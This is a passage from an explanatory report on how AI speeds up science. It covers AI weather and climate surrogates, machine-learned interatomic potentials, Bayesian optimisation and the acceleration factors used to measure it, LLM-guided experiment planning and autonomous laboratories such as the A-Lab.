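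ECMWF trained the ensemble version of its own AI model, AIFS, on 38 years of ERA5 and eight years of operational analyses. The model takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The ensemble version makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, and forecasters use the spread between them to judge how uncertain the weather is. According to ECMWF, it is over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the saving comes from its coarser grid of about 30 km, compared with about 10 km for the best physics-based global models. ECMWF began running AIFS operationally in 2025 and switched to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version's errors in wave height are about 10%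 lower than the physics-based system's.

The US weather agency, NOAA (2025), introduced three forecasting systems that use AI in December 2025. The first, AIGFS, makes a single 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than that model but their strength worse. The second, AIGEFS, is an ensemble of 31 forecasts and needs 9% of the computing of the physics-based ensemble. NOAA describes its skill both as comparable to the physics-based ensemble's and as extending useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The third combines the 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones and consistently outperforms either set alone. It needs 109% of the computing of the physics-based ensemble, so it uses the speed of AI to improve accuracy rather than to save computing.

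Google's weather models are probably the most accurate currently available. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature forecasts over land in 2022, scoring them by how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But a standard statistical correction alone improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%, so the 25% figure overstates the AI's advantage over the forecasts used in practice. Google released a successor, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026.

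The resources needed to train these models are easy to overlook because most were spent long ago. Based on figures from ECMWF (2026), producing ERA5 took as many resources as about 83,000 high-resolution physics-based forecasts. A centre that replaced 51 such forecasts four times a day would need more than a year to save that much. But ECMWF made ERA5 for other purposes, and AI developers could use it for free. NOAA started from a model that Google DeepMind had already trained, and TechSpot notes that NOAA's savings leave out the energy used for training.

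Each extra AI forecast takes so little computing power that people can make forecasts that were impractical before. FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes software ECMWF is piloting that runs AI forecasts on desktop-like machines, so that public institutions can make their own.

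Preparing the data that a forecast starts from is also slow. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that centres produce a global analysis only every six hours and need about three more hours to publish it. The latest analysis is therefore always 6 to 12 hours old, however quickly the AI model runs. WeatherNext 3 avoids this delay by also using satellite images that are about an hour old, and it makes a new forecast every hour.

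### Forces between atoms

Chemists use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons, to calculate the energy of a group of atoms. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take eight times as long. A machine-learned interatomic potential approximates DFT's results, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

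The network's inputs are the type and position of each atom, and its output is the total energy E. The force on atom i follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i,

where r_i is the atom's position. To simulate a moving molecule, the computer calculates all the forces, moves the atoms by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), and starts again. One nanosecond takes a million steps, which is why speed matters so much.

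In 2025, Meta and its partners published OMol25, a dataset for training such models. It contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) combined it with four other datasets to get nearly 500 million structures, from drug-like molecules to catalysts, and trained a family of general-purpose models on them. Training took roughly 10²² arithmetic operations.

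The small UMA model from March 2026 calculates 24 steps a second for 1,000 atoms on one graphics processor. That is about two million steps a day, or two nanoseconds of simulated time. If each step needed an hour of DFT, those steps would take more than 200 years. About 240 of these processors can calculate as many steps in a day as there are structures in the training data. Because Meta released the trained models, most chemists don't have to pay for the training.

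Wood and colleagues measured the errors of their models against DFT and compared them with rough targets for practical use. The table gives the average errors of the small 2026 model in thousandths of an electronvolt.

| Prediction | Average error | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per atom in inorganic crystals | 17.4 | 10–20 |
| Energy per atom in molecular crystals | 1.0 | 1–3 |
| Total energy of molecules with unfamiliar compositions | 44.2 | 43 |
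| Binding to unfamiliar catalysts | 64.5 | 100 |
| Binding inside unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks | 302.5 | 100 |

Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. UMA's error for new types of framework is three times the target, and the larger UMA model is barely better. A chemist could still use it to discard hopeless candidates, but would have to check the rest with DFT, which raises p. The models also treat each electric charge as a separate label, so they have little basis for predictions about a charge that was missing from the training data. And they connect only atoms within 6 ångströms of each other, so they calculate no force between a catalyst's surface and a molecule that starts 7 ångströms above it.

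A long simulation is a harder test than a single prediction because the atoms may drift into arrangements unlike any in the training data. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested general-purpose potentials against experimental measurements and recorded how many simulations finished. The time per step varied only fourfold between the models, but practical efficiency, which also accounts for failed simulations, varied more than 53-fold. A chemist who picks a potential by its speed per step may well get one of the slowest in practice.

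### Outside the training data

A simulation based on physical laws can, in principle, handle a situation that has never occurred, because the laws still hold. A neural network relies on correlations in its training data, which may not hold when conditions change. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt gives an example in *AI and climate modeling update* (2026). In most weather data, the next few hours look much like the last few, so a network learns to predict little change. If a researcher suddenly warms the simulated ocean, the network tends to keep the air as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

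In the AI Model Intercomparison Project, described in *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), climate scientists ran their AI models with the whole ocean surface 2 °C and then 4 °C warmer. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics-based models give a plausible range of results to compare with. Schmidt reports that the AI models' responses varied widely and were mostly unreliable, although the same models do well at short-term forecasts.

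AI climate models can get even past warming wrong. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) compared how much warming the models produced between 1981 and 2014, a period included in their training data. The best did about as well as physics-based models, but others produced little warming. The AI models' results also varied two to six times as much as those of the physics-based models. Most of the AI models reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, although they received no data on carbon dioxide or ozone, its main causes. They must have learned the trend from something else that changed at the same time, and there is no reason to expect that link to hold in a different climate.

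A surrogate can also go wrong when someone improves the simulation it depends on. Clare and colleagues found that when ECMWF updated its physics-based system, the temperature errors of the first version of AIFS grew by up to 20% because the new analyses differed from the ones it was trained on. Further training on the new analyses removed nearly all of the increase.

### Record heat and tropical cyclones

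Forecasts of extreme weather are the most disputed case. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and the errors grew with the size of the record. The group concluded that AI weather models cannot extrapolate well to unprecedented conditions.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) objects that the test was bound to give this result. The three models each produced a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error, a common choice for such models, learns to predict the average of all likely outcomes. If there is a 90% chance of 36 °C tomorrow and a 10% chance of 42 °C, the best average forecast is 36.6 °C. If the temperature then reaches 42 °C, that forecast looks 5.4 degrees too low, though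 there was nothing wrong with it. A test that uses only days when a record fell will always find such misses, and more of them for bigger records.

The fairer test is whether an ensemble gives a record the right probability, and the newer AI models are clearly better at this for heat. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. They counted records against the years 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had training data up to 2021, which may have already included heat as extreme as a few of these records. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted against 1979–2021 and still found AI ahead for heat and cold, with a lead for heat that grew as the records got more extreme. For wind, AI's lead shrank with bigger records and longer forecasts.

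Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored, but underestimated the strongest winds. In an earlier experiment, described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the highest class.

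A surrogate can probably predict events that are new to one region much more easily than events that are new to the whole globe, which would explain the success with heat and the failure with Category 5 storms. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in July 2022, but the training data contained plenty of such days in Spain, and one network covers the whole globe. When researchers remove every very strong cyclone from the training data, the network has no examples from other regions to learn from.

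### Uncertainty estimates and physical constraints

If users could tell when a surrogate was likely to be wrong, they could send just those queries to the slow simulation and keep p small. The usual way to tell is to train several networks from different random starting points and see where their predictions differ, since they tend to differ where the training data doesn't determine the answer. WeatherNext 2 combines four such networks. WeatherNext 3 uses only two but randomly switches off parts of them for each forecast, which has a similar effect and requires less training.

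Such estimates of uncertainty can be accurate. In the heat study, records occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble had implied three days ahead, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were off by about 3%. But the estimates can still be wrong, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Chalumeau and colleagues found errors in the AI models' uncertainty estimates for cyclones.

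Developers can also build physical rules into the network. AIFS now has a final layer that prevents negative rainfall and keeps fractions such as cloud cover between 0 and 1. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that this substantially improved rain forecasts. UMA's small and medium models calculate forces from the energy instead of predicting them separately, which prevents a simulated molecule from gaining or losing energy without a physical cause. These rules exclude some impossible answers but don't determine which of the possible ones is right. Schmidt suggests instead changing the training data by using physics-based models to simulate sudden, almost random changes in ocean temperature, which would teach a network what really causes the air to warm.

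### Faster is not the same as truer

Some AI speed-ups leave the simulation's physics unchanged. Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026), in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, had Claude Code translate about 74,000 lines of an ocean model into a language that runs on graphics processors. The translation took weeks, while such work has usually taken specialists years, and the new version runs 1.6 to 3.7 times faster per machine. Surrogates give much larger speed-ups, but they can be unreliable in conditions outside their training data, a risk the translated model doesn't have. Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, describe a second translation, in which the old and new versions differed from each other about a hundred times less than either differed from the real ocean, so the model's accuracy was almost unchanged.

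A surrogate trained on simulations is likewise limited by their accuracy. UMA's errors are measured against DFT, so a version of UMA with no measured error would still have DFT's errors. This limit seems to explain why winds are too weak in AI cyclone forecasts. ERA5 is known to understate the strongest winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds.

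Training on observations can remove this ceiling. Rasp and colleagues trained WeatherNext 3 partly on readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, satellite estimates of rain, and records of past cyclones. They kept 5% of the land stations out of the training, and the model predicted temperatures there with substantially lower error than competing global models. For rain, Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) gives an improvement of up to 60% measured against a satellite product that was also in the training data, but 10% measured against rain gauges, which are the better guide to rain at ground level.

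ECMWF's prototype AI-DOP is a separate way of predicting the weather rather than a surrogate for a simulation. It learns from observations alone and needs no analysis, either for training or to start a forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) says AI-DOP can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving.

Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in WeatherNext 3 over the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the polar oceans, where there are few weather stations. They fixed most of these biases by adding 2,000 invented stations to each hour of training data, with readings taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based system.

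## How does AI help choose the next experiment?

A surrogate can make a simulation take very little computing time, but a physical experiment still takes time and materials, so it matters which experiments researchers run. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction and can vary the temperature, the concentration, the amount of catalyst and the reaction time. With ten settings for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and the chemist may have the budget for only 50. In the four-stage model, choosing those 50 well raises γ, the chance that a test succeeds.

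### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation chooses each experiment from a model's predictions and its uncertainty about them. It works as a loop:

1. Run a few experiments spread over the possible conditions, often at random.
2. Fit a model that gives a mean and an uncertainty for every untested condition.
3. Score each condition by how useful it would be to test it.
4. Run the experiment with the highest score, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2.

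The Bayesian optimization loop ends when the experiment budget runs out. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method back to the 1960s, and engineers used it for decades before it became popular in machine learning. It works best with fewer than 20 variables and at most a few hundred experiments.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Suppose the chemist's starting guess for every condition is 8, with a standard deviation of 2, and the first experiment gives 10. If the result at some other condition has a correlation ρ with the tested one, the prediction for it becomes

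mean = 8 + ρ × (10 − 8), standard deviation = 2 × √(1 − ρ²).

A nearby condition with ρ = 0.9 now has a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.87. A distant condition with ρ = 0.1 has a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 1.99, so we have learned almost nothing about it from the experiment. As results come in, the uncertainty shrinks around the tested conditions and stays large elsewhere.

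### Expected improvement

The chemist could always test the condition with the highest mean, but the search might then get stuck around the first good result. Always testing the most uncertain condition would waste experiments on hopeless ones. The most common score, expected improvement, balances the two. It is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

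EI = E[max(f − f*, 0)] = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here f is the unknown result, f* is the best result so far, and μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose the best result so far is 10 and the chemist has to choose between two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
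|---|---|---|
| Mean (μ) | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| z | 2 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 10 | 98% | 37% |
| Expected improvement | 0.2 × 0.977 + 0.1 × 0.054 = 0.20 | −0.5 × 0.369 + 1.5 × 0.377 = 0.38 |

The chemist runs B first, although it will probably fall short of 10. A is almost certain to beat 10, but only by about 0.2, whereas B, when it succeeds, beats 10 by about 1 on average. If B then gives 11, A is no longer worth testing, because it would have to come out eight standard deviations above its mean to beat that. If B gives 9, the record is still 10 and the chemist probably tests A next.

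Expected improvement accounts only for the next experiment. Frazier shows that it is the best possible rule if only one experiment remains, the results contain no noise, and the researcher must finally choose a tested condition. When more experiments remain, a test can also be worth running because it gives information about other conditions. A rule called the knowledge gradient accounts for this. It helps only a little when measurements are exact but can help a lot when they are noisy.

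### Measuring the gain

There are two common ways to compare an optimiser with a reference strategy. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments each needs to reach the same target:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs / experiments the optimiser needs.

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = optimiser's best result / reference's best result.

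If random search needs 60 experiments to reach a yield of 60% and the optimiser needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random search has reached 48% after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 60/48, or 1.25.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed such comparisons for self-driving labs, in which an algorithm selects experiments and machines run them in a loop. They found 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger when there were more variables.

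The link with the number of variables makes sense, because random search gets worse quickly as variables are added. Suppose a good result requires every variable to be in the right third of its range. With two variables, one condition in nine is good, and random search has an even chance of finding one after about 6 experiments. With four variables, only one in 81 is good, and an even chance takes about 56 experiments. An optimiser can learn from failed experiments which part of each range to avoid, so the number of experiments it needs grows more slowly. But the trend is loose. The largest factor, 100, comes from a problem with four variables, while two problems with ten variables have factors of 8 and 15.

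Enhancement factors, which compare the measured property itself with that from random search, are much smaller. Adesiji and colleagues found factors between 1 and 2. The gap between the best possible result and a typical one limits how large they can be. In a study of 3D-printed structures, for example, the optimiser needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search, but its structures were at most about 1.2 times as tough as those random search found with the same number of tests. The advantage usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for the chemist's four variables, and then shrank as random search caught up.

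AI can speed up or slow down a search for new materials, depending on the goal. *Benchmarking the Acceleration of Materials Discovery by Sequential Learning* (Rohr et al., 2020) simulated searches through four sets of 2,121 catalysts whose performance was already known from experiments. Using earlier results to choose each experiment cut the number needed by up to 20-fold compared with picking at random, but only in specific scenarios. Some models were substantially slower than random picking when they did not suit the goal. For instance, a search that keeps testing close relatives of its best catalyst may find one good material quickly, but it is a poor way to find all the good ones.

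### What is the factor of six measured against?

Few laboratories choose their experiments at random, so a sixfold gain over random search does not mean that a laboratory will work six times faster. Adesiji and colleagues list 33 acceleration factors in detail, and sorting them by reference strategy shows how much the choice of opponent matters:

| Reference strategy | Number of factors | Median factor |
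|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 19 | 5 |
| A grid or another evenly spread design | 6 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |

Researchers have to choose the size of a grid in advance, and a finer grid can raise the factor without any change in the optimiser. The factor also depends on the target. The 3D-printing study appears twice in the list, with a factor of 18 for reaching the grid's best result and 56 for reaching the optimiser's own best result. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for thin metal films, in which the optimiser needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random ones, more films than any laboratory would have made at random.

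The remaining two factors, both 1.3, come from comparisons with human choices. In one case, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the optimiser needed 10. Optimisers have least to offer on problems like this one, with only one variable. In the other case, on battery electrolytes, random search was 1.3 times as fast as a human, so experts are not always harder to beat than random search.

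In a 2021 study, 50 expert chemists competed against an optimiser on a reaction with ten variables, using yields that researchers had already measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Expert knowledge therefore helps most at the start, so a good chemist may be the better choice if a laboratory can run only five experiments.

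Most of the benchmarks also replay old data. In 19 of the 33 cases, the researchers took a table of finished experiments and let the optimiser look up each result as if it had just run the test. This requires no new experiments, but the optimiser can choose only conditions that someone has already measured. Replays don't seem to inflate the results, though. Their median factor is 5, against 18 for the seven comparisons that used new physical experiments. Four of those seven used a grid or another evenly spread design as the reference, which probably explains much of the difference.

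Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving labs, and only about 40% had a benchmark. A group whose optimiser barely beat random search has little reason to publish the comparison.

### Set-up experiments

Before an optimiser can start, someone has to run experiments to find out which temperatures are safe, which concentrations clog the tubes and how noisy the measurements are. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave these experiments out.

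Suppose a group runs 50 experiments to set up an optimiser, which then reaches the target in 10 more, while random search would need 60. The published acceleration factor, which leaves out the setup experiments, is 60/10 = 6. Including them gives 60/(50 + 10) = 1, so the optimiser saved no experiments. If random search would have needed the same 50 experiments to find safe limits, the fair figure is (50 + 60)/(50 + 10), or about 1.8.

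The gain returns if the group can reuse the set-up for similar problems. When only the optimiser needs the 50 set-up runs, the factor over k searches is 60k/(50 + 10k):

| Searches with the same set-up | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 5.7 |

In a real case almost as extreme as the invented one, Bateni and colleagues looked for quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) that emit as many photons as possible for each photon they absorb. They first made 150 samples spread evenly over nine variables, the best of which emitted 1.51 photons per photon absorbed. They then trained an optimiser on these samples, and it reached 1.58 after four more experiments. The review lists an acceleration factor of 37.5, apparently 150 divided by 4. That figure doesn't measure how many experiments a laboratory starting from nothing would save, because the optimiser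 also needed the 150 training samples. It took 154 experiments in total to reach 1.58, and nobody knows how many evenly spread samples it would have taken to get there.

### When is another test worth its cost?

Acceleration factors don't include the cost of a test or the value of a success. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) includes both in a model called prioritised search. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, q, and the researcher tests the candidates in order from highest q to lowest. The first success is worth 1 and each test costs c. The search ends with a success, or when the next candidate's q is below c, because the test would then cost more than it is worth on average.

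If n candidates are worth testing, the results depend only on their probabilities:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

average number of tests = 1 + (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + …, with n terms.

Each term in the second formula is the chance that the search reaches that test. The expected profit is the chance of success minus c times the average number of tests. The table compares a weak predictive model with two possible results of replacing it with a better one, when c is 0.05.

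| | Weak model | Better model finds strong candidates | Better model rules most candidates out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success chances from the top | 10%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 6%, 4% … | 30%, 20%, 10%, 4% … | 25%, 4% … |
| Candidates worth testing | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Average number of tests | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Expected profit | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, better prediction makes success more likely and the search shorter. In the last column, the chance of success falls because the team learns from the better model that most candidates aren't worth testing. Profit still rises, since the team stops early and can spend the money on another project. Someone who counted only successes on this project would conclude that the AI had made things worse.

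The basic version of prioritised search always tests the candidate most likely to succeed, whereas Bayesian optimisation may select a less likely one, such as candidate B. The two methods agree when successes can differ in value. Agrawal and colleagues build on a 1979 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives each option a reservation price. An option's reservation price is how good the best result so far would have to be for the expected improvement from testing that option to equal the cost of the test. The researcher tests the option with the highest reservation price first.

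Suppose a test costs 0.1. One option has a 10% chance of paying 10 and another has a 50% chance of paying 2, so both are worth 1 on average. The first has a reservation price of 9, because 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1, the cost of the test. The second has a reservation price of 1.8, because 0.5 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.1. The first option should be tested first, because if it succeeds there is no need to test the other.

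### One at a time or all at once?

An optimiser learns most when it sees each result before choosing the next test, but this can be slow. If an optimiser needs 10 experiments to match the result of 60 random ones, its acceleration factor is 6. But if each experiment takes a month, the optimiser's 10 take ten months in a row, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 60 random ones side by side in one month.

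Agrawal and colleagues find that testing candidates one at a time is better when tests are fast, but testing them all at once is better when tests are slow and delay is expensive. A team that tests everything at once pays for every test, even if the first candidate would have succeeded, so with the weak model in the table, only four candidates are worth testing instead of five. The chance of success falls from 34% to 30% and the profit from 0.13 to 0.10, but the team has its answer after one round instead of an average of 4.2.

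Many groups test in batches. An optimiser can propose, say, eight conditions at once and refit its model after all eight results are in. This is much faster than testing one condition at a time, but the optimiser can't use the result of one test to choose another in the same batch.

Better prediction is more useful when testing is faster, and vice versa. A chemist with a good ranking of 1,000 molecules gains less from it if she can test only two a month than if she can test two a day. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI may bring little without heavy investment in testing capacity, which is one reason to have robots run the experiments. They also warn that a field may get stuck running slow tests in parallel, because neither faster equipment nor a better model brings its full benefit without the other.

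### Language models as planners

A standard Gaussian process starts with no knowledge of chemistry or biology, while an LLM's training data includes many papers on both. LLMs should therefore make good first choices, as the expert chemists did. It is less clear whether LLMs learn from the results.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether an LLM agent uses experimental results to choose the next experiments. The agent looked for genes that affect the production of an immune signal, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds. One version saw the true results after each round, and another saw the same results shuffled so that they no longer matched the right genes. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the agent found 59.4 relevant genes on average with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. Random picks would have found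 about 23. The agent's prior knowledge was clearly useful, but the agent made almost no use of the experimental results.

Gupta and colleagues also write that classical methods consistently did better than LLM agents, but their detailed results are more mixed. On the immune-signal task, a Gaussian process found 147.8 genes, far more than any LLM. But on three of the five gene datasets, Claude found more than either classical method. The classical methods had to rely on gene descriptions from much smaller LLMs. Today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may use feedback better.

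For chemical reactions, *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) favoured LLMs. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, reconcile the findings by distinguishing between types of problem. LLMs do well when the choice is between categories, such as different solvents, and the literature covers similar reactions. Bayesian optimisation is often better when the chemistry is little studied and the search must rely mainly on its own results.

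They also describe a catalyst search with 25 variables, in which human experts and an LLM each had 160 experiments. The LLM kept to a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The experts tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate LLM runs. But the experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, compared with about one hour for the LLM, which also completed experiments twice as fast. An acceleration factor counts only experiments, so it would not include this saving.

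Möller and colleagues combine the two methods in a system called Óptima. A researcher describes the goal in ordinary language, and an LLM agent turns it into variables, limits and a target, then writes a program that runs the Bayesian optimisation. The program chooses the experiments by itself, and the agent steps in when something goes wrong or the plan needs to change. In a five-day campaign on a chemical reaction, Óptima raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The campaign cost less than one directed by a human, even with substantial LLM fees, and used much less starting material.

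In another campaign, the agent sought a liquid that meets a surface at an angle within 1° of 65°. It noticed and corrected a measurement failure halfway through, and reduced the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded, correctly, that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target. A plain optimiser would have kept testing until the budget ran out. A single comparison with a human-directed campaign is weak evidence of typical savings, but the system removes a practical obstacle, since many chemists don't know how to set up Bayesian optimisation.

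### Experiments with people

Economists and psychologists rarely tune temperatures, but they also have to decide what to test next and how. A typical online experiment has hundreds of paid participants who read instructions and then make decisions. If the instructions are confusing, the researchers may have to throw away all the data. Charness, Jabarian and List (2023), in *Generation Next*, suggest several ways in which LLMs could help:

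- **Wording:** An LLM drafts several versions of the instructions and comprehension questions, and researchers or pilot participants pick the clearest.
- **Piloting:** Simulated participants go through the experiment before real ones do, to reveal coding errors and confusing passages.
- **Support:** A chatbot answers participants' questions during the experiment, which is hard for human staff when hundreds of people take part at different times.
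- **Monitoring:** An agent looks for signs of inattention or cheating, such as contradictory answers or long absences from the page, and reminds people to concentrate.

A chatbot could also adapt the experiment as it runs. If a participant finds a puzzle too easy, the chatbot can make the next one harder, which measures ability more precisely with the same number of puzzles. Bayesian optimisation chooses chemical conditions in a similar way.

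The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Piloting with simulated participants has the most support, from the survey comparisons of simulated and real respondents. But those comparisons measured whether the answers matched, not whether simulated participants misunderstand the same sentences as real ones. An LLM may understand a badly worded instruction that confuses a tired person on a phone.

As evidence that AI can support participants during an experiment, Charness and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistants made workers more productive. This evidence is indirect, because answers to participants, unlike answers to customers, must not influence the decision under study. The randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers is more relevant, although the LLM in that study asked questions instead of answering them. For monitoring, they cite a 2020 study that tracked participants'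 browser activity with ordinary scripts. It shows that such tracking is possible, but not that an LLM would do it better. They report no test of LLM-written instructions in experiments.

Two of the promised benefits also conflict. Charness and colleagues expect chatbots to give all participants a consistent experience, which an experiment needs so that its groups differ only in the treatment. But they also want chatbots to adapt explanations to each person. If people in the treatment group ask more questions, they will get more tailored help than the control group, and researchers may mistake the effect of the help for the effect of the treatment.

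Researchers can check for this by randomly assigning the chatbot as well as the treatment. With 400 participants, they could give 100 people the treatment and a chatbot, 100 the treatment alone, 100 a chatbot alone, and 100 neither. If the treatment has the same effect with and without the chatbot, the help has probably not distorted it. However, this check could easily miss a small distortion, because if answers vary about as much in each group, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the treatment effect estimated from all 400 people.

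## How much laboratory work can AI and robots carry out?

A chatbot can help run an online experiment because everything happens on a screen. In most of chemistry and biology, someone has to weigh powders, pipette liquids and carry samples between machines. Robots can take over much of this work, which raises δ, the number of tests per scientist. The resulting speedup depends on the other delays in each experiment.

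### Inside a self-driving lab

The A-Lab, which belongs to the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues describe its three stations in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). The first station weighs and mixes the ingredients and puts them in small heat-resistant cups. A robotic arm then loads the cups into one of four furnaces at the second station. After the cups cool, another arm takes them to the third station, which grinds the product and measures it by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regular rows of atoms in a crystal, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify the crystal.

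Software connects the stations in a loop:

1. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five recipes for the target material, and a second model proposes a temperature.
2. The robots carry out the recipes.
3. Other models estimate from the X-ray pattern which crystals the product contains and in what proportions.
4. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the lab moves on to the next target. Otherwise an algorithm picks new ingredients based on the reactions seen so far, and the robots try again.

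Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, builds its laboratory from carts. Each cart holds one instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robotic arm that moves samples between the instrument and a transport track. Staff can rearrange the carts for a different kind of experiment, and scheduling software runs many experiments on the same carts at once. The samples travel in plastic plates with 384 small wells, each holding a separate reaction.

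### Longer hours, parallel runs and fewer errors

A self-driving lab can be faster than a person for several reasons. The simplest is that robots work at night and at weekends. The A-Lab's first campaign ran nonstop for 17 days, or 408 hours, which is about ten working weeks for a person. The gain is smaller for steps that need no attention, such as heating a sample in a furnace, because these continue after a chemist goes home.

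Lab robots still need some human help at night. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab, the experiments stop and a graduate student gets an alert, then tries to fix the problem from bed using the lab's cameras (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

Running samples side by side also saves time. A plate in Ginkgo's laboratory holds four copies each of 78 different mixtures, plus controls, all reacting at the same time. A person can also fill a plate or put several cups in a furnace, so the robot's main advantage is that it can keep doing this for hundreds of plates.

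Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. In its first campaign, the lab tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. A researcher working at a hundredth of that rate would test one recipe every five days, which is slower than a chemist who bakes one sample a day. The factor of 100 therefore only makes sense if the lab has become much faster since then, or if the researcher in the comparison spends most of the week on other things.

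Robots can also make fewer errors, but this takes work. When OpenAI and Ginkgo began the experiments on protein production described below, the standard deviation among copies of the same mixture was sometimes more than 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff tested by hand how well the machines dispensed each liquid and changed several of the solutions, after which the standard deviation on a typical plate was 17% of the mean. Because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, going from 40% to 17% improves precision as much as making about 5.5 times as many copies (40/17, squared).

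Automation can also introduce errors that a person would probably catch. In one case, the AI converted units incorrectly, and the robots filled a whole plate with mixtures of glucose and ribose that could not produce any protein.

### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab's first paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, November 2023), reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that these compounds would be stable or nearly so.

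Outside researchers raised two objections. One was that the X-ray patterns did not identify the compounds beyond doubt. The lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it had to compare its samples with patterns simulated from calculated structures. Different crystals can have similar patterns, and many of the samples were mixtures whose peaks overlapped.

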